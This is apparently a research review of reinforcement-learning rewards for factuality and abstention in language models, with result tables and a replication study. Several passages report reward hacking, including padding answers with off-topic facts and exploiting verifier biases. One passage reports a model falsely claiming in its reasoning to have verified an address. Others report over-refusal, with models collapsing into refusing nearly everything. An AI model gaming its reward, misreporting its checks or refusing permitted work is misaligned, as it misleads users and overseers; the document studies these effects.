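J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The constants a and b set the weights. An answer that does not separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format gets −1, whatever it contains.

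The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. Because precision alone favors answers with few claims, the second term increases with the number of supported claims, at a diminishing rate.

The third term discourages answers that are true and detailed but don't address the question. Without it, a model could score well on the first two terms by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Xilun Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in early experiments. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

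As Amatya and colleagues point out, the first term already rewards length. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 16/21, or 0.76, at the same precision. The effect is strongest for very short answers, since a single true claim scores 0.50 and ten true claims score 0.91. The first term therefore discourages one-sentence answers even when a is zero.

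A heavily weighted detail term can outweigh the penalty for false claims. With a = 0.1, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 28 (71% precision) scores 0.99 before the relevance judgment, while one with 8 out of 10 (80%) scores 0.95. With a = 0.01, the more precise answer scores higher.

Xilun Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 questions for training. They used 3,000 for SFT, sampling ten answers to each and keeping the most precise. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, with four answers per question. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 high-end graphics processors.

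The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the untrained model's.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO: precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO: precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
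| GRPO: precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| GRPO: all three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| GRPO: all three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The main model sets *a* to zero, so its reward uses only precision and relevance. It raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, without lowering the win rate. Precision rose most on FACTORY, a set of difficult, human-checked questions, from 22.2% to 54.8%.

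The precision-and-detail model is a clear case of reward hacking. It has the best precision in the table and the worst win rate, because it padded its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term removed most of this padding, but the problem returned when the detail weight rose to 0.1.

The main GRPO model was only slightly more precise than the DPO model (68.1% against 67.8%), but its answers were more detailed and had a higher win rate. The two models differed in both training method and reward, because the DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone and the main GRPO model also had the relevance term. The precision-only GRPO model is a fairer match for DPO. It was ahead by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate, so training on current samples seems to help. Adding the relevance term raised GRPO's win rate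 by almost 11 more points.

Xilun Chen and colleagues considered human checking too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer, so they used VeriScore for both the reward and the final grade. They used a different language model for each, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned the quirks of one verifier. But a weakness in VeriScore's method would affect both the reward and the grade.

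VeriScore also scores only the final text, so the reward does not directly depend on whether the reasoning is accurate. In one published example, the model gives a hospital's address in its reasoning and says it has verified the address before, although it had no search tool.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Tong Chen and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) gives no partial credit. It is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

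One method uses prompts from real conversations with chatbots, with up to ten web pages collected for each prompt before training. During training, a search selects the eight passages that best match an answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer in one pass. Because this reward doesn't require extracting claims and checking each one, it ran two to four times as fast as one based on VeriScore.

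Under the verifier's instructions, neither an omission nor a claim that the documents do not mention counts as an error. VeriScore, by contrast, treats such unmentioned claims as unsupported. Binary RAR is therefore less likely to penalize a true but obscure fact, but an answer with an invented detail that no retrieved page covers can still receive the full reward. This gap could be large, since inconclusive claims far outnumbered contradicted ones in Song and colleagues' test.

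Tong Chen and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. These results are for the larger model, Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, and a language model grades the answers. The last column averages ten tests of general abilities, including AlpacaEval.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Ability average |
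|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with a general quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary retrieval-augmented reward (RAR) reduced errors the most and left general abilities roughly unchanged. Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate, as ordinary DPO had in the FLAME experiments.

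In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false. On short questions, the model often said "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it, declining 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about well-known and obscure subjects. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was the same as before training, so the model had not lost the facts.

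Tong Chen and colleagues stopped training if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any test of general abilities. They used the same tests to help select the model and to show that training did little damage to those abilities, which weakens the evidence.

Their case against continuous scores is that partial credit lets a model gain from changes in style or topic that don't make it more truthful. To test this, they tried three intermediate rewards:

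- **VeriScore with a cutoff:** answers scored 1 if at least half their claims had support, and 0 otherwise. The model's general answers still got worse, so a yes-or-no reward is not enough by itself.
- **The share of claims that no document contradicts:** the model produced true but less relevant statements.
- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier:** the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

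They conclude that the reward must be binary and judge the answer as a whole. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tested, but are weaker evidence against Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward, because the VeriScore reward in the table appears to have lacked a relevance judgment. Xilun Chen and colleagues had found that answers became less helpful without one.

A binary reward, however, strongly favors short answers and teaches the model little from long ones. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, and the verifier catches every error. An answer with 30 claims then earns the reward about 4% of the time, and an answer with 10 claims about 35% of the time. In a group of eight answers with 30 claims each, there is about a 70% chance that all eight contain an error. Every reward is then 0, and the model learns nothing about which answer came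 closest.

In one comparison by Tong Chen and colleagues, the incentive to write less led the model to give brief, uninformative answers when the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, but a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Yet their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and still performed well, so developers probably have to tune this setting for each model. The penalty keeps the model close to its old, more informative style, which serves much the same purpose as the detail and relevance terms in the other reward.

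### Tracing verdicts back to the words

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the tokens of true claims in a bad answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematical reasoning, where the decisive step in an answer thousands of tokens long gets the same credit as routine text.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to reward each claim separately in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. In their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), the model being trained also checks its own answers. It splits each answer into sentences, extracts the claims from each sentence, and compares them with passages from Wikipedia. It gives each claim one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim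 is, from 1 to 5.

These labels produce two rewards. The truthfulness reward is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and its size depends on how informative the claim is. Unlike in FActScore, an error in an important claim can therefore reduce the reward more than an error in a trivial one. The informativeness reward, calculated for each sentence, grows with the number and importance of the sentence's claims, but more and more slowly. It discourages the model from refusing most questions or giving only brief answers.

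RLFH then locates each claim in the answer by finding the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters or words that occurs in the same order in both the claim and its source sentence. It places the truthfulness reward on the token where the claim ends. If the chemist's biography includes the claims that she was born in Leeds and taught at Oxford, and only the birthplace is right, the reward is positive at "Leeds" and negative at "Oxford". PPO credits each reward to the tokens that led up to it, so the penalty for a false claim does not apply to text written after it.

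Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions, on a second set of questions, and on biographies. To see whether the finer rewards helped, they also combined the same feedback into one reward per sentence or per answer. The table gives the average FActScore across the three tests.

| Where the reward goes | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
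|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Once per answer | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Once per sentence | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Once per claim | 68.6 | 66.8 |

Claim-level rewards worked best for both models, though the gains over no training were small, at 4.7 and 3.0 points. This is consistent with the success of Binary RAR, because the per-answer reward in this experiment was a sum of partial credits, while Binary RAR's reward depends on whether the answer is free of errors.

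Some of the improvement came from the models saying less. Qwen2.5-7B responded to 73% of the biography prompts before training and 59% after. Its false claims per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but its true claims also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5. Llama-3.1-8B made nearly as many true claims after training but responded to slightly fewer of the prompts.

Using the model as its own judge worked at least as well, on average, as using a fixed judge of similar size. Llama's biographies, for example, shrank to about 7 true claims with Qwen2.5-7B as a fixed judge, compared with 17 when Llama judged itself. But Wen and colleagues warn that a model might make an error and then approve it, leaving people with little chance of noticing. Checking against Wikipedia reduces this risk, but the model can still misread a passage.

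### How the three rewards compare

| | Xilun Chen and colleagues | Binary RAR | RLFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | The answer, from counts of its claims | The answer as a whole | Each claim and sentence |
| Claims with inconclusive evidence | Lower the reward | Have no effect | Lower the reward |
| Checking | Searches and verifies claim by claim | Compares the answer with stored pages in one pass | Uses the policy to extract, verify and rate every claim |
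| Likely shortcut | True statements off the topic | Short answers, or claims that no page covers | Fewer answers, or approval of its own errors |
| Main safeguard | Relevance judgment | KL penalty | Informativeness reward |

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models separately with a VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR, and measured F1 over five sets of long answers. The F1 scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. Both rewards raised F1 by more than six points for Llama-3.1-8B and by one or two points for Qwen3-14B, but changed it by less than one point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

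The results for the two smaller Qwen models fit poorly with the large gains that Tong Chen and colleagues reported. F1 penalizes a model for leaving out true claims, but the number of true claims in that study's biographies had hardly changed, so the choice of measure probably does not explain the whole difference. At the least, which of these two rewards developers use seems to matter less than which model they train and how they train it.

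### Later changes to these rewards

A model can learn to exploit its verifier's mistakes during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this in medicine and science, using a language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. The stronger verifier reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. These results are a reason for caution about RLFH, whose verifier is only as good as the small model being trained.

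*FARCA* (2026) tries to limit the effect of unreliable verdicts. Its verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, which FARCA converts into a reward of 2h − 1. A claim with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.8, a score of 0.5 gets 0, and a score of 0.1 gets −0.8. FARCA then weights the reward by how much the verdict depends on key sentences in the evidence, on the theory that a verdict with a clear basis is more trustworthy.

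*BALTO* (2026) changes how the reward is divided among tokens. Each token in a hallucinated passage gets an advantage of −1, neutral tokens get 0, and each token in a faithful factual passage gets N⁻/N⁺, the number of hallucinated tokens divided by the number of faithful ones. In an answer with 20 hallucinated and 80 faithful tokens, each faithful token gets 0.25, so the faithful tokens total +20 and the hallucinated ones −20. This should weaken the incentive to write less, because the total reward for true claims equals the total penalty for false ones.

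*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. Its reward also includes a score for general quality and, unlike Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward, a penalty for excessive length.

Luo and colleagues instead used SFT to train the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before answering, and to rely only on the reliable steps in its answer. To make the training data, they labeled the steps with VeriScore and had GPT-5 revise the final answers accordingly. This beat both rewards on all four models, raising F1 on Qwen3-8B from 65.6% to 69.1%.

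## When does a reward teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Rewards for long answers affect abstention only indirectly, because a model can leave out a doubtful claim and still write the rest of the answer. A response to a short factual question is right, wrong or "I don't know", and whether a model learns to abstain depends largely on the reward for each.

### The answering threshold

Let c be the reward for a right answer, a the reward for abstaining and w the reward for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining earns a. Answering therefore pays only if:

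p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Right (c) | "I don't know" (a) | Wrong (w) | Answering pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 9/10 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else has the same threshold, so penalizing errors encourages abstaining only if abstaining scores higher than an error. Adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the threshold either, so 2/1/−1 is equivalent to 1/0/−2.

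Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward for long answers, is an extreme case. "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts no document, so the confidence threshold for answering is 1. The KL penalty probably kept the trained model from refusing everything.

### A group of eight answers

The threshold describes the best possible policy, but GRPO only compares responses within a group. Suppose a model samples eight responses to one question, and two are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The last three columns show the advantage of each kind of response.

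| Rewards (c/a/w) | Group mean | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/0/0 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1/0/−1 | −0.375 | 1.60 | 0.44 | −0.73 |
| 2/1/−1 | 0 | 1.51 | 0.76 | −0.76 |

Under 1/0/0, training discourages the abstention and the errors equally. Under 1/0/−1, the abstention's reward of 0 is above the group mean of −0.375, so training reinforces it. In general, GRPO reinforces abstention when the share of right answers among the attempts (here two in seven, or 29%) is below the threshold. Training under 1/0/−1 reinforces the right answers even more than the abstention, and if they later outnumber the wrong ones, it will discourage abstention.

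Schulman's advice to teach "I don't know" by imitation first is important because a model that abstains 1% of the time produces an abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight responses. The other groups contain no abstention to reinforce. Making wrong answers less likely shifts probability to other responses, but very little of it goes to a phrase the model almost never uses.

### The case against right-or-wrong grading

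Kalai and colleagues add a second cause of hallucination to their argument about pre-training: right-or-wrong grading discourages models from abstaining. Their lower bound on the errors of base models comes from comparing two tasks, generating true statements and recognizing them. Take a pool of statements, half drawn from error-free training text and half picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. A language model can sort this pool if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

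generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to statements above the cutoff.

In the proof, each error the model accepts has a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many errors must also generate them often. When the model rejects valid statements, the probability it should have given them must go elsewhere. Valid statements below the cutoff can hold a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors unless the model is miscalibrated.

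For example, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The model therefore rejects the true date along with the others and misclassifies half the pool. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

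Pre-training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a nonzero δ could lower its loss by rescaling the probabilities above the cutoff. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated by this measure. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

Their result about birthdays that appear once in the training text also depends on the number of training examples, N. The bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

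The argument about grading depends on the first row of the threshold table. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer with invented facts. Such tests favor guessing, as in the birthplace example. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models to reason, often uses the same grading as its reward, so it can teach those models to stop refusing.

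Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 for t = 0.9. Some national exams already penalize wrong answers and tell students so. They want to add stated thresholds to established benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because they expect lower scores on those benchmarks to outweigh good results on a separate hallucination test.

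### Objections and replies

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, notes two limits of Kalai and Vempala's framework. The framework covers only text generated without a prompt, and it treats any statement the source text could contain as a fact. A later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the framework to include prompts and abstention. It also defines valid statements separately from the training distribution, so a true statement can be missing from the text. It still assumes that the text contains no errors, but Kalai and colleagues say such errors would probably raise the model's error rate further.

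Web search doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. The theory fits long answers less well, because it counts a biography with one false claim and a biography with ten as equally wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their three outcomes ignore how serious an error is.

A bigger gap is that the paper by Kalai and colleagues shows which behavior grading rewards but does not test how much grading has shaped real models. In a talk, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Later experiments have tested the effect of using the same grading as a training reward, but not how much leaderboards influence developers.

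### Training with three outcomes

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with GRPO and a reward of 1/0/−1. The training questions came from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and they tested the models on CRAG and three other sets. These are average results without retrieved documents, in percent:

| Model and training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
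| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: SFT | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: 1/−1/−1 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: 1/0/−1 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: none | 22.7 | 15.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: SFT | 21.3 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: 1/−1/−1 | 28.6 | 0.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: 1/0/−1 | 18.6 | 68.5 | 12.9 |

When training treated abstentions as errors, the models almost stopped abstaining, as the theory predicts. The three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point for Llama and four for Qwen. When the models could use retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

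Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which amounts to a test of the threshold formula. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, in percent:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

A higher threshold produced more abstentions and fewer errors. Wei and colleagues concluded that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which uses the same weights as that reward. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

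*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with rewards of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also added 1 if the output had the required format, or subtracted 1 if it did not, and added a fact score between 0 and 1, the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. The correctness term alone has a threshold of two thirds. With the fact score included, the threshold is (2 + fᵣ − fₐ)/3, where fₐ is the score for reasoning that leads to an answer and fᵣ is the score for reasoning that leads to a refusal, so it can fall anywhere between one third and 1.

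The test used 300 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. For Skywork-OR1, wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 60.3% and refusals rose from 21.3% to 37.7%.

The DeepSeek model answered only 1.7% of the questions correctly, both before and after training. After training, it still attempted about 59% of the questions and got 97% of those wrong, whereas a model that applied a threshold anywhere near two thirds would have refused almost everything. The reward made the model more cautious but didn't teach it to identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

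Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward for refusing. With the format and correctness terms but no fact score, the error rate was 60.7%, close to the full method's 57.7%. With only the format and fact terms, it was 80.7%. When Ren and colleagues scored refusals −1, the same as errors, refusals rose early in training and then fell, and the final error rate was 78.7%. They attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors, but that penalty can't favor refusing when refusals also score −1, so the fact score may have caused it.

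In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build the model's uncertainty into the reward. They sampled six answers to each training question, counted the question as known if at least one was right, and called the model honest about it if all six meant the same thing. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times therefore counts as honest but lacking knowledge. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, plus a value from −2 to 2 that depends on the question's category.

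This extra value is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out of the threshold formula. The threshold stays at 0, and the reward never favors abstaining over guessing. As this would predict, reinforcement learning contributed little. Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of short questions and measured precision as the share of known questions it answered correctly. They also measured truthfulness, the share of all questions that the model either knew and answered correctly or did not know and declined to answer.

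Ordinary SFT reached 61.5% precision and 38.2% truthfulness. SFT with the question's category written into the prompt reached 72.3% and 44.5%, and PPO raised these to 73.8% and 45.7%. Across four test sets, PPO increased precision by an average of 1.20 points, but by only 0.33 points when Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment.

### Collapse into refusal

A reward that favors abstention can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions from Google searches, with the same 1/0/−1 reward as TruthRL. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still fell sharply early in training.

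Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. These numbers are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Lowering the reward for abstaining therefore does not weaken the training signal toward it in such a group, as long as abstaining still scores above an error. Abstaining probably also spreads easily because the same "I don't know" fits every question, while each right answer fits only one.

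KARL changes the reward based on the group of answers sampled for a question. If at least one answer is right, right answers earn 1, and abstentions and errors earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar, sampling 256 answers per question before training and rewarding abstention where all 256 were wrong. This lowered TruthRL's score, which they attributed to labels that became outdated as the model changed. KARL avoids this by using the current group.

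This rule gives a much lower threshold than TruthRL's. In a group of eight, an abstention earns 1 only if the other seven answers all fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁷ if all seven are attempts. Abstaining then earns a higher average reward than answering only when p is below about 20%. Larger groups lower the threshold further.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a 1/0/0 reward to encourage answering, and the other half use KARL's rule. In the second, all questions use KARL's rule. The results on NaturalQuestions are in percent:

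| Model and training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: 1/0/0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: 1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: none | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: 1/0/0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: 1/0/−1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

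KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL's reward but also more wrong ones, as would be expected from its lower threshold for answering. When Gao and colleagues used a first-stage reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either an abstention or a wrong answer on all questions, Llama stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, so the final model still answered every question and got 44.5% wrong.

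The same reward can also produce very different refusal rates. Llama abstained on 54% of NaturalQuestions after Gao and colleagues trained it on that dataset, but on 25% after Wei and colleagues trained it on CRAG. The two teams may also have used different prompts and settings, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

### When is a refusal excessive?

Some of TruthRL's loss of right answers follows from its reward, although Gao and colleagues see the loss as a sign of excessive caution. A threshold of one half requires a model to decline questions that it would answer correctly 40% of the time.

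Comparing Llama's results on NaturalQuestions under 1/0/0 and 1/0/−1 gives a rough check on whether its refusals were justified. The model trained with 1/0/−1 declined 53.6% of the questions and gave 21.4 percentage points fewer right answers than the model trained to answer everything. If the latter shows what the abstaining model could have achieved, about 40% of the declined questions would have had right answers. That is below the one-half threshold for answering under 1/0/−1, so the refusals were justified on average. The model may still have declined many questions that it would almost certainly have answered correctly.

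Refusals can also spread to tasks outside the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, Llama trained with 1/0/−1 abstained 28% of the time and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it abstained 11% of the time and its accuracy was 62.5%. Imitation can cause far worse over-refusal. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed, it declined 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, a benchmark on which it had previously scored 83%. The model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% of the problems.

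### Who should choose the threshold?

The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows the Llama results on NaturalQuestions in points per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and, for a wrong answer, the penalty that matches each threshold.

| Training | t = 0 (penalty 0) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
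| 1/0/0 | 56.3 | 12.6 | −74.8 | −337.0 |
| 1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 0.4 | −68.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 | −107.6 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three trained models scores best at some threshold, but at 0.9 none of them is better than a model that refuses every question. A developer who trains with one fixed reward therefore decides for all users how readily the model answers, even though someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz can tolerate more errors than someone who needs the dose of a drug.

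Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on the likely harm from an error, but they consider this impractical because that harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They prefer to state the threshold openly, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, so that one model can adapt to all three. Benchmark designers would then choose the threshold for tests, and people who deploy or use a model could choose it in practice. Averaging the scores over many thresholds can also produce a scoring rule for stated confidence.

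For this to work, training would have to vary the penalty along with the threshold in the prompt. The model would also need a good estimate of its own chance of being right. The DeepSeek model in the KnowRL experiment clearly lacked one, since it still answered most SimpleQA questions and got almost all of those wrong.

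## Do the published factuality gains hold up when others repeat them?

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that invented the methods, and each team chose its own base model, questions and scoring. In a preprint from October 2026, Amatya and colleagues repeated five of these methods. FLAME and FactAlign use offline preference optimization. KnowRL, FAITH and the VeriScore-based GRPO method of Xilun Chen and colleagues, labelled FactGRPO in the preprint, use on-policy reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup, then used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same tests on the resulting models. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method substantially beat the original Llama model on the shared tests.

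### Repeating the original experiments

| Result | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography FActScore over ordinary SFT and DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against that model on general instructions | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: gain in F1@100 from training Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
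| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

FLAME's factuality gain reproduced at about half its published size, but the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and the judge they used is no longer available, so the replication had to use substitutes, which may explain part of the lower win rate.

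The failure to reproduce FactAlign's gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amatya and colleagues left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had already found no gain without it. In contrast, the released FactAlign version of Llama-3-8B scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model on 190 prompts, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

The FactGRPO run had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and it trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. This shows that a short run with an adapter is not enough, but it is weak evidence about the full method.

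KnowRL was very sensitive to its training settings. The released configuration uses a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. With that higher rate, or without the preliminary SFT stage, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of the training questions. With the SFT stage and the paper's rate, it refused 0.2%. In both cases, refusing earns a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below two-thirds, so the reward alone does not determine how often the model refuses.

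### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite widespread misconceptions, for the common tests. The results are percentages, and the share of wrong answers is 100 minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: right, of those attempted | TruthfulQA: right |
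|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 15.5 | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 8.9 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

FactGRPO is the best model on SimpleQA by accuracy alone, but it gave 38 more wrong answers per 100 questions and fewer than two more right ones. FLAME, by contrast, declined to answer more often, which raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted but left its share of right answers about the same.

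The untrained model already declined to answer 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left little room for improvement from a method that works by teaching abstention. The two models that Ren and colleagues trained with KnowRL had more room to improve, because they declined only about 20% before training.

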